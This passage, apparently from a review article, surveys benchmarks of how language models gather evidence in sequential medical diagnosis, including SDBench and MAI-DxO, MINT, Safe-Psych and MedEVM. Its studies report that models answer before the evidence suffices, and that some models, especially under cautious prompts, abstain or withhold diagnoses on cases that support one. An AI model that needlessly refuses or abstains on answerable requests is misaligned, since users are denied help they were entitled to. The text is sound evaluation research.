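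The review couldn't confirm that the invented results match what the real patient's tests would have shown, because nobody ran those tests. A transcript in the paper, which labels each reply as real or synthetic, shows how much a diagnosis can depend on invented results. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Microsoft's diagnostic system first ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the most likely diagnosis. After an invented blood test came back normal, the system moved it to third, behind Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. An invented biopsy then showed the cells that the system had listed as proof of Erdheim-Chester disease, and invented X-rays showed the matching changes in the leg bones.

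Because the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, it can easily invent textbook results. Real tests sometimes miss a disease that is present. If invented results rarely miss it, ordering tests helps more in SDBench than in a hospital. A single transcript can't show how large this effect is, but testers could measure it by reporting how often the decisive finding was invented.

*Safe to Stop?* (2026), which uses the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, handles missing results differently. When the model orders a test that has no recorded result, it is told so and is still charged for the test. This avoids inventing results but brings back the clue that SDBench removed, although the charge penalizes ordering tests to look for that clue.

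### Judging the answer

A second model, o3, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or five counts as correct. Four means the core disease is right but a minor detail is missing or slightly wrong, so treatment would stay largely the same. A diagnosis in the right general category but with the wrong cause scores three, which counts as incorrect.

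To check the judge, physicians graded 56 diagnoses from Microsoft's most accurate system and 56 from human participants. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The lower figure understates the agreement, because when nearly all the answers are correct, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements reduce kappa sharply. The physicians and the judge disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and the judge was stricter in four of those.

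### Cost as a second score

SDBench discourages indiscriminate requests by adding up what they would cost. A language model translates each test order into standard US billing codes, and the software looks up the prices in a large health system's 2023 price list. Questions and physical examination cost $300 per visit, however many questions the model asks, and a visit ends when the model orders a test. A model therefore spends less if it takes a thorough history before ordering tests. Ten questions before the first test cost $300 in total, while the same questions with tests after each one would cost $3,000, plus the price of the tests.

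Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the price leaves out pain, delay and the risk of the procedure. They give each system separate scores for cost and accuracy. Combining the two into one number would require putting a price on a wrong diagnosis.

Microsoft's own entry is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, the software behind the hand-sanitizer case described earlier. Its panel of five doctors divides the work as follows:

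- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would tell the panel as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would tell it little.
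- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, gives a diagnosis. In one version, the panel has a budget and can cancel tests after seeing their estimated prices. In another, the ensemble, several panels work on the case independently and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The ensemble pays once for each test that any of its panels ordered.

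| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as an ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel with a budget was about as accurate as plain o3 at less than a third of the cost. The ensemble costs $4,787 more per case than that panel and is 5.6 percentage points more accurate, which is about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying for a curable cancer but not for a condition that clears up by itself.

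Most of the accuracy gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians comes from o3 itself rather than the panel. With no budget limit, the panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points. That increase wasn't statistically significant, but the reduction in cost was. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points.

The savings may not carry over to other models and cases either. *GraphDx* (2026) presents a rival system and compares it with MAI-DxO on hospital records, using the model DeepSeek-V3. MAI-DxO spent $1,497 per case, and the rival spent $340. Developers usually tune their own system more carefully than a competitor's, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the result is a reason to doubt that the panel always saves money.

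### How fair is the comparison with physicians?

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same gatekeeper through a chat window. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. The best of them solved 41% of their cases.

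The physicians weren't allowed to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. So the 20% figure describes generalists working from memory on cases that a journal chose for their difficulty. In practice, many of them would have looked things up or referred the patient to a specialist. Because every patient in the set has something seriously wrong, the test also can't show how often a system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who is well.

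Two other differences favoured the physicians. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the main figures for the AI systems cover all 304, and the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have remembered them. The physicians also made their requests one at a time, while the models could send several at once. When Nori and colleagues ran the o3 panel both ways on the 56 cases, its accuracy was 83.9% each time, but asking one at a time lowered the cost from $5,084 to $3,991, probably because one result can make the next test unnecessary.

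A revised version of the study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, addresses some of these objections. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the new version compares MAI-DxO with general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, and adds cases from a database of emergency admissions. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the journal cases, while physicians solved 22% without aids and 36% with them. The same report gives scores of 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for the physicians on the emergency cases.

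So the original four-to-one ratio depended heavily on the choice of cases and the ban on reference works. With aids, the ratio is 2.3 on the journal cases and 1.7 on the emergency cases. The lead is still large, but the comparison is still with generalists. 박 also reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle diagnoses this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, plan to test the system on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

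We can learn little about the newest models from these figures. The news reports don't name the language model that MAI-DxO used, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the results depend heavily on that choice and that the system's gains are limited in emergencies. *SDBench*, the project's public page (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), now offers code that other researchers can use to run their own comparisons, with GPT-5 as the default model. They need a licence for the journal cases and accreditation for the hospital records. Five fully invented cases are open to anyone but are meant only for trying out the software.

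### No score with all the facts

The 2025 paper has no full-information arm, so SDBench can't provide the gap between full-information and sequential performance. Its scores also don't separate poor questions from misread replies. One version of the panel, called Instant Answer, diagnoses from the opening summary alone.

Earlier studies gave models entire cases from the same journal series, but their scores aren't comparable with SDBench's. One study, by McDuff and colleagues, asked for ten possible diagnoses, whereas SDBench accepts only one. A proper comparison would give the model all the findings in a case file, without the experts' discussion, and use the same judge. A tester could also give one model's finished transcript to another model and ask for a diagnosis. If the second model solved the case, the first had requested enough evidence but misinterpreted it.

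### Noticing, naming and acquiring

Older medical tests had a more basic problem because a model could often do well without asking anything. MediQ (2024) turned short multiple-choice exam questions into conversations in which the model could question a patient but not order tests. AgentClinic (2024) put models in a simulated clinic and took some of its cases from the *New England Journal*'s multiple-choice picture quizzes. CRAFT-MD (2025) also tested models in conversations with patients. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a fairly small model answered 60 to 70% of MediQ's cases correctly from the opening information alone, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model knows what to ask.

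Huang and colleagues built a test, MT-InfoSeek, in which the designer knows exactly which facts are missing. Suppose a model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle as candidates. A set of facts is sufficient if learning them would settle the answer whatever they turned out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set is called k. Here k = 3, and the set consists of whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The model may need only one of these facts, since an animal with gills must be the shark, but k is the number needed in the worst case.

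The model gets the same opening once for each answer that is still possible. With four possible answers, a model that always guesses "dolphin" without asking is right one time in four. The full suite has 5,251 problems in logic, arithmetic, gene regulation, medicine and the game of Twenty Questions. The main models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Three tasks measure whether a model notices that facts are missing, whether it can name them, and whether it can get them.

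To test whether models notice missing facts, Huang and colleagues asked them how many facts a logic problem lacked. The models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. When a problem lacked two or more facts, they gave the right number less than half the time. When it lacked exactly two, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

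Naming the missing facts was harder. When models had to pick the smallest sufficient set from a list of unknowns, none chose it exactly more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. This standard is strict, since a model fails if it names both necessary facts plus one it doesn't need, but scores that gave credit for partial overlap were also low. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little, so the number wasn't their main difficulty.

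To test how well a model acquires evidence, the model is made to request one fact per turn and decide when to answer. Huang and colleagues score the evidence separately from the answer, using a measure called final sufficiency, which records whether the facts the model obtained determine the answer. They also ran a control that SDBench lacks, in which they gave the models all the missing facts. The models then solved the logic problems, so their failures when they had to ask for facts came from not gathering enough of them.

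A poor first question mattered little. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with those in which only the second was, and for 12 of 14 models the rates of final sufficiency were within five percentage points. Persistence seemed to matter more as problems grew harder. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and final sufficiency rose from 0.19 for the easiest logic problems to 0.66 for harder ones. This can't show that making a model ask for longer would help, because the sample of models is small and stronger models may be the ones that keep going.

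The medical problems come from decision trees in clinical guidelines, so the order of questions matters. A doctor facing pelvic pain first establishes whether it is acute or chronic, and the answer determines which examination comes next. Models were less accurate when they asked in the wrong order, even if they eventually obtained every necessary fact. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order, so the models must have been misusing evidence they already had. Not knowing the guideline may have caused both the wrong order and the errors. Accuracy rose substantially when Huang and colleagues supplied the decision trees word for word, which fits that explanation, although the models still made mistakes.

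An experiment with Twenty Questions shows more directly that gathering evidence and using it are different abilities. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed set of questions and answers and asked each to name the hidden object. The stronger models named it correctly more often.

### More turns with the same number of words

A model that asks good questions should benefit from more turns, because each reply can guide the next question. But more turns usually also mean more words, and the extra words alone could raise the score. MT-PingEval, a test from Google DeepMind (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), removes this ambiguity by keeping the total number of tokens constant.

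Two copies of a model play a cooperative game in which each has information the other lacks. In one game, the first player sees a photograph and the second must pick it out from six, or say that it isn't among them. In another, each player has a table of people and they must find the one person who appears in both. Each player may write up to 128 tokens, split equally across its turns, and a game has 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns in total. With two turns, one player summarises what it knows and the other answers at once. Players with 16 turns could in principle send the same summary in pieces, so a capable pair should never do worse with more turns, and should do better if they use the replies to ask about what matters.

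In most cases, the models did no better with more turns. In the photograph game and a similar one with geometric shapes, every model did worse, mainly because they stopped too soon. With 16 turns available in the photograph game, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, although the prompt encouraged players to continue until they were completely sure. In a third game, with questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16 when it could reason privately before each message. Without private reasoning, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that private reasoning and conversation may partly serve the same purpose.

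In the game with tables of people, scores rose clearly with more turns because the players mostly proposed one person after another until they found a match, not because they asked good questions. With 16 turns, a program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with private reasoning. The rising scores were therefore not evidence that the models were making good use of the conversation.

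Because the budget is fixed, a message can hold only 16 tokens, or about a dozen words, when there are 16 turns, and a player can't save unused tokens for later, so some of the decline may come from having to write in fragments. The same model also plays both sides, so a failure may come from a bad question or a bad reply. These are easier to tell apart in a test with a fixed gatekeeper.

These drawbacks may explain why Huang and colleagues found more benefit from extra turns. In their logic and gene problems, every question brings back one reliable fact, however short the message, and models often learned more of what they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns than when they asked them together. But in some of the arithmetic problems, limiting models to one question per turn often led them to stop early and guess, much as they did in the photograph game.

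In recordings from an earlier study, pairs of people playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86 to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models. Each pair used only about 60 words per game. The median turn was five words long, and a typical game took four turns. The comparison is rough because the people were speaking, had no word limit and always knew that the picture was there to find, but they also had to tell it apart from 12 others.

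## Answering before enough evidence is in

In some of the tests described so far, models stopped early. In the photograph game, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns. But to call an answer premature, a tester has to show that the evidence was insufficient when the model gave it. Researchers have done this by moving the question to the end of the conversation, asking experts when they would have answered, and deleting the right answer from a list of options so that no choice is justified.

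### The same question, first or last

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, built a test called MINT from 1,035 multiple-choice cases and ran 11 models on it. A language model splits each case into pieces, and the tester releases one per turn, for about nine turns on average. In the question-first version, the tested model sees the question and the answer options before any of the facts. It must reply "wait", "answer" or "change" at every turn, and it is told to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last version, the tested model gets the same pieces in the same order but doesn't see the question until the final turn, so it can't answer early.

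MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, supplies 600 of the cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these cases for four models. The last column is recalculated with abstentions counted as wrong.

| Model | All facts at once | Question last | First answer | Final answer | Abstained | Final answer, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 94 |
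| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 73 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 38 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 79.0 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 68 |

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, solves 95.5% of the cases with full information. When the evidence arrives in steps, its first answers are right only 76.5% of the time, but its final answers are right 94.8% of the time, because it corrects a wrong first answer in 20.0% of cases and abandons a right one in only 1.7%. The loss is therefore almost entirely in the first answers, and a reader who acts on them gets a wrong diagnosis in nearly one case in four. In the sharded writing and coding tasks, by contrast, even a model's best attempt was much worse than with full information.

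In these revisions, commercial models moved from wrong to right up to 10.6 times as often as from right to wrong. A model that solves 95% of cases with all the facts will replace most of its wrong guesses and few of its right ones once it has those facts. This is a simpler explanation than the hidden capacity for self-correction that Fang and colleagues infer.

Other models recovered less well. Med42-70B, an open model specialised for medicine, answered before seeing a single fact in 99.9% of cases, despite the instruction to wait. On MedQA, it was right 38.5% of the time from the question and four options alone, compared with 25% for random guessing. Answering early did lower this model's final score, which was 68.3%, compared with 79.0% when the question came last. The paper also reports that deferring the question improved the model's accuracy by 62.6 points on a set of dermatology cases,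 but this figure compares guesses made without any facts (29.3%) with answers based on all of them (91.9%).

### Where the abstentions went

In the published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, gave correct final answers 93.2% of the time and abstained 21.7% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures must leave out cases in which the model never answered. If abstentions count as wrong, Claude's final accuracy drops to about 73%, and that of MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, drops from 76.4% to about 38%.

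These two models lost accuracy in the question-first version because they waited too long to answer. When the question came last, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained in only 2.0% of cases, so the facts were probably sufficient. The instructions don't say how many turns there will be, so the model may have been waiting for more evidence. The same could happen in the sharded conversations.

The same paper uses a different denominator for cases with laboratory results. Those scores seem to count every case, including abstentions, so a reader can't compare them directly with the main results.

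### How early is early?

The paper's summary reports that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, but that figure comes from an analysis of GPT-5-mini alone. Of those early answers, 18.5% were wrong. The models differed widely in when they first answered. In nine-turn cases, Med42-70B gave its first answer at turn 1.0 on average, GPT-5-mini at 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 6.5 and MedGemma-27B at 7.2. Models that waited longer generally lost less accuracy on their first answers, although those that waited longest also abstained most.

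The options make it easier to answer early, because a model can choose the most plausible of four diseases without enough evidence to name one on its own. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the MINT cases with and without the options and asked for the diagnosis after the last fact. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Models' first answers on MINT would probably be less accurate without options too, but nobody has tested whether models would also wait longer before answering.

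### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of evidence prompt models to answer. In ten-turn cases, they moved the laboratory results to turn 2, 5 or 10. With the results at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75.0% of cases. With the results at turn 5 or 10, it did so in 13.9% and 8.3% of cases, respectively. For diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, the share at turn 2 was 88.0%, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

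These percentages are less reliable than they look. The paper describes 249 cases with laboratory results, but all the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, 25 in one group and 11 in the other. The fall from 75.0% to 8.3% is also partly automatic, because a model can't give its first answer at turn 10 if it has already answered, and GPT-5-mini usually answers well before then. A fairer comparison would be how often the model answers at turn 2 when some other finding appears there.

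Early laboratory results also did not make first answers noticeably worse. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones. According to the paper's summary, holding back such evidence prevents a drop of up to 23.3%, but that number matches the effect of changing when the question was asked. With late laboratory results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.1% on its first answers when the question came first and 92.4% when it came last, a difference of 23.3 points.

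Answering right after a laboratory result can also be good reasoning, for example when a blood test nearly settles the diagnosis. MINT can't separate such answers from hasty ones because nobody marked the point in each case where the evidence became sufficient.

### An expert's stopping point

For *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) asked psychiatrists to mark the point at which enough evidence was in. Their test, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has three to five sections, which the model receives in a fixed order: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, psychiatric examination, psychological examination and other relevant diagnoses. In one published example, the first section describes a woman with agitation, hallucinations and delusions of persecution. The second adds that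 her symptoms began when she stopped her treatment.

Two psychiatrists read each complete note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. If it did, they named the diagnosis and the earliest section at which the evidence was sufficient. The researchers used these judgments to set the correct action for every stage. The model should ask for clarification until it reaches the section the psychiatrists named, and diagnose from that section on. If even the complete note is insufficient, the model should ask for clarification until the last section and then abstain.

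Nine models answered in free text, and GPT-5.4 sorted their replies into the three actions. The case ended when a model gave a diagnosis, while a model that requested specific information received the next section. The final prompt stated that no more information was available, which removes one of the uncertainties in MINT.

With a neutral prompt, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before the experts' stopping point. When the first section required clarification, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1-24B asked for it more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time.

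The test itself encourages models to answer too early. At every stage, the neutral prompt tells the model to give a diagnosis and its code, adding only that more information may follow. A model that does so at the first stage is marked as premature and sees nothing further. The sorting rules also count a "provisional" or "working" diagnosis as a commitment unless the model asks for something specific. Psychiatrists routinely write working diagnoses at admission, so some of the answers marked as premature may be only working diagnoses. The results with a prompt that allows the model to wait are better evidence about its judgment.

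### Errors in both directions

Presacan and colleagues define two error rates:

Under-abstention = insufficient cases the model diagnosed / all insufficient cases

Over-abstention = sufficient cases the model abstained on / all sufficient cases

They measured both by giving models the complete notes, with instructions to diagnose only if the evidence supported a reliable diagnosis. Under-abstention exceeded 60% for most models. Four of the models ran five times each, with these average results in percent:

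| Model | Under-abstention | Over-abstention | Extra abstention on insufficient notes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B | 91.6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 14.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.0 | 20.7 | 10 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 24.0 | 58.3 | 18 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more often a model abstained on an insufficient note than on a sufficient one. A perfect judge would score 100, and a model that abstained at random would score zero. Mistral is barely better than GPT-5.4 at telling the two kinds of note apart. It looks far more careful in the under-abstention column mostly because it abstains more often overall.

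Whether that is an advantage depends on how much harm each error does. The psychiatrists judged about 9% of the notes insufficient. Among 1,000 notes with that proportion, GPT-5.4 would make about 63 unsupported diagnoses and 132 needless abstentions, while Mistral would make about 22 unsupported diagnoses and 531 needless abstentions. Using Mistral would avoid 41 unsupported diagnoses but add 399 needless abstentions, which is worthwhile only if an unsupported diagnosis does at least roughly ten times as much harm as a needless abstention.

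The under-abstention rates are also the less certain of the two, because they are based on fewer than 100 insufficient notes. The models read these notes whole, so the rates measure whether a model accepts that a finished record is inadequate, which is a different skill from waiting for the next section.

### How far the experts agreed

Experts can disagree about the right stopping point. The two psychiatrists agreed on whether a note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa was only 0.59, but most notes were sufficient, and this imbalance lowers kappa. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by the imbalance, was 0.87. A third psychiatrist settled the disagreements. When the first two psychiatrists both considered a note sufficient, they chose the same section as the stopping point 94.1% of the time. When they chose different sections, the researchers used the earlier one.

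The psychiatrists had also read the whole note before marking the stopping point. Someone who knows how a case turns out can easily see the answer in its opening lines, so the psychiatrists may have placed the point earlier than they would have in a real admission. Both choices make the test lenient, so a diagnosis that came too early by this standard would probably also be too early by a stricter one.

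The psychiatrists agreed on the diagnosis more often when it could be less specific. They chose the same full code from the World Health Organization's classification in 79.9% of cases and the same broad group, such as mood disorders, in 89.5%. When GPT-5.4 diagnosed from a complete note, it matched the reference code 40.5% of the time and the broad group 85.8%. The same evidence may therefore be enough to say that a patient has a mood disorder but not to say which one. This makes a stopping point hard to interpret unless the tester also specifies how precise the answer must be.

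### What waiting would have gained

In Safe-Psych, premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made at the experts' stopping point, at every level of precision. This comparison can't show how much answering early reduced accuracy, because the two groups contain different patients. A better experiment makes the model wait, then measures its accuracy on the same cases.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested this with MedEVM, a set of 1,050 published case reports, each split into about 26 observations. After each observation, the model either waits or chooses one of ten diagnoses, which it can't then change. The stopping point is the first observation at which the evidence rules out all nine wrong diagnoses. Three language models identified this point independently. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed, and people checked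 some of them.

The researchers then blocked every answer before the stopping point and let the models choose when to answer from there on. Among the cases that a model had originally answered too early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The models could often solve these cases with enough evidence, but had originally answered before they had it.

Waiting has its own cost, which the table shows in percent. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

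| Model | Answered too early | Never answered | Correct, all cases | Correct, answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.3 | 39.3 | 42.9 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0 | 16.4 | 50.9 | 61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.6 | 5.3 | 60.2 | 64 |

Kimi K2.6 answers too early most often and has the highest score over all cases. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely answers too early and has the lowest score, but it is the most accurate when it answers. It was also one of the three models that set the stopping points, so it had marked the evidence as sufficient in the cases it left unanswered.

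In MedEVM, Feng and colleagues count a correct early answer as an error, since the model was lucky. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, count only wrong early decisions as unsafe. Their rule scores only the outcome, so it rewards lucky guesses. The MedEVM rule penalizes a model for stopping even at 95% certainty, if one rival diagnosis remains possible. Under optimal stopping theory, stopping then can be right if waiting for more evidence carries a penalty. MedEVM has no penalty for waiting, so an early and irrevocable choice gains nothing.

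Yang and Wu also measured how often models ask needless questions. They showed three newer models 50 invented patients with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence, without saying how much was missing. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more item or refer the patient to a clinician. Given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions on identical evidence, so haste evidently varies between models.

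Models seem more likely to answer when they have more evidence, even if it is still insufficient. *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, releases evidence in three stages, and the first two don't provide enough for a diagnosis. Models committed to an answer in 1.2 to 13.7% of cases at the first stage and 45.4 to 81.2% at the second.

### When the model decides what to ask for

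A fixed stopping point works only if every model sees the same evidence in the same order. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) let 32 models request data on 20 difficult blood cancer cases and measured how much of the available information each obtained. Every case has three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. The models averaged 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, often missing the genetic results that determine treatment.

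Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate overall (correlation 0.69), but this may be because stronger models are better at both.

The researchers also looked for premature closure in the models' written reasoning. It was among the most common faults, but they found faults of any kind in only 8.8% of the 1,008 reasoning records they examined, though only 41.6% of third-round diagnoses across all the models were fully correct. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to detect that it stopped too soon, because the model may reason soundly from the facts it has without mentioning the ones it didn't request.

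### Taking away the right answer

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used a test that needs no stopping point. They took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa, and deleted the correct option from half of them. The model could choose an option or abstain. Any choice on an altered question is wrong, so they measured how often the model chose one instead of abstaining.

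They ran five models with a baseline prompt and a cautious prompt, which said the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The figures are the percentage of altered questions on which each model chose an option.

| Model | MedQA, baseline | MedQA, cautious | AfriMed-QA, baseline | AfriMed-QA, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 | 53 | 45 |
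| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 | 68 | 47 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 | 73 | 34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 | 74 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 | 82 | 66 |

The test is inexpensive and its scoring is unambiguous, but it measures something narrower than premature closure. The model has all the facts of the case from the start, and they may be enough for a diagnosis. Only the correct option is missing. A model that chooses the nearest option may have concluded that the examiner made a mistake, or may be answering as it would on exams where one option is always right. Results on this test also don't predict how a model behaves when evidence arrives in steps. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an invalid option, whereas its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, was reluctant to answer at all in MedEVM.

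Questions with a missing fact are closer to the problem of answering too early. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of such questions, though they did well on complete ones. Models sometimes recognised that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models almost never mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one when asked directly.

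### What a cautious prompt costs

In the removed-answer study, the cautious prompt reduced invalid choices from about 70% to 48% on average. For four of the five models, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by an average of only one percentage point. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the unaltered ones.

Caution prevented many more correct answers in Safe-Psych. When the prompt told models to diagnose only on sufficient evidence, premature diagnoses fell substantially and more diagnoses came on time, but many patients never got a diagnosis even though their notes supported one. The difference probably comes from the answerable cases. The models find ordinary exam questions easy and are confident about them, so telling them to answer only when confident seldom stops them. Psychiatric notes often leave some doubt even when experts consider them sufficient,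 so the same rule blocks many good diagnoses. A test that pairs unanswerable questions with easy ones will therefore understate how many correct answers are lost to caution.

Other details of the prompt matter too. Huang and colleagues didn't tell models how many turns they had, because stating a limit can change when a model stops. Scores are therefore hard to compare between tests that give different instructions about waiting, even if the cases are the same.

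Better decisions about when to stop testing can prevent many wrong diagnoses while losing few right ones. *Safe to Stop?* adds a separate program that estimates, after each test result, how likely the model's current diagnosis is to be wrong. The program then accepts the diagnosis, lets the model order another test or refers the patient to a clinician. When the model decided when to stop, it diagnosed everyone and was wrong 30.8% of the time. When the program made this decision, the model diagnosed 78.8% of patients and was wrong in 16.9% of those. Per 100 patients, wrong diagnoses fell from 31 to 13 and right ones only from 69 to about 65, with fewer than half as many tests. The paper calls these results exploratory because its authors had seen the evaluation answers during earlier development, and the results come from a single small model. An error rate also needs to come with the share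 of cases answered, because 16.9% would be unremarkable if the system had referred nine patients in ten.

### When an early answer is right

In an emergency, a doctor often has to act before knowing the diagnosis, as the Geneva internists did when they admitted the man with damaged lungs. Sending a patient to hospital requires less evidence than naming the disease, so a fair test needs a separate stopping point for each decision.

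Handler and colleagues partly allow for this in a second experiment, which uses questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria. When a question lacked context but suggested no danger, they counted an answer as premature if it didn't ask for clarification. Models did this in 73 to 96% of cases. When a question lacked context and might be urgent, they counted only answers that failed to direct the patient to urgent care, which models gave in 5 to 36% of cases. They conclude that models respond better to signs of danger than to missing information. That may be true, but the two rates measure different failures. For example, a model that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital without asking a question would never be counted as failing on those urgent cases.

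An early answer is also harmless if the model can revise it and nobody acts on it in the meantime. GPT-5-mini's first answers in MINT are harmless in this way if the user knows more facts are coming and reads the last reply. The same answers would be dangerous in a system that orders treatment as soon as a diagnosis appears.

More evidence doesn't always lead to better answers. In *Safe to Stop?*, the small model was wrong in 28.3% of cases with only the patient's history and in 34.3% after a full set of tests. Stopping earlier was often better for this model.

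Skilled reasoners may also need fewer questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested resident physicians and language models with the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases, allowing up to 20 turns each. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and used 40% fewer turns. The quickest model stopped after five turns and was right in 25% of cases, which the paper presents as a sign of premature stopping. But that is only two points below the models' average, so the models that kept asking gained little from the extra turns.

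## Keeping several explanations open and revising them

A model can gather plenty of evidence and still consider only one explanation. In the hand-sanitizer case, o3 with a plain prompt kept ordering tests after it had settled on antibiotic toxicity. A test that records only the point at which a model stops gathering evidence would miss this mistake. A model that corrects its answer may also have considered only one explanation at a time. GPT-5-mini replaced most of its wrong first answers in MINT, but the scores can't show whether it had been considering the right diagnosis all along or only after a late fact pointed to it.

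### Lists of possible diagnoses

The simplest check is to ask the model to list the possible explanations, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model lists the possible diagnoses, then chooses tests, gives a final diagnosis and proposes treatment, receiving more facts along the way.

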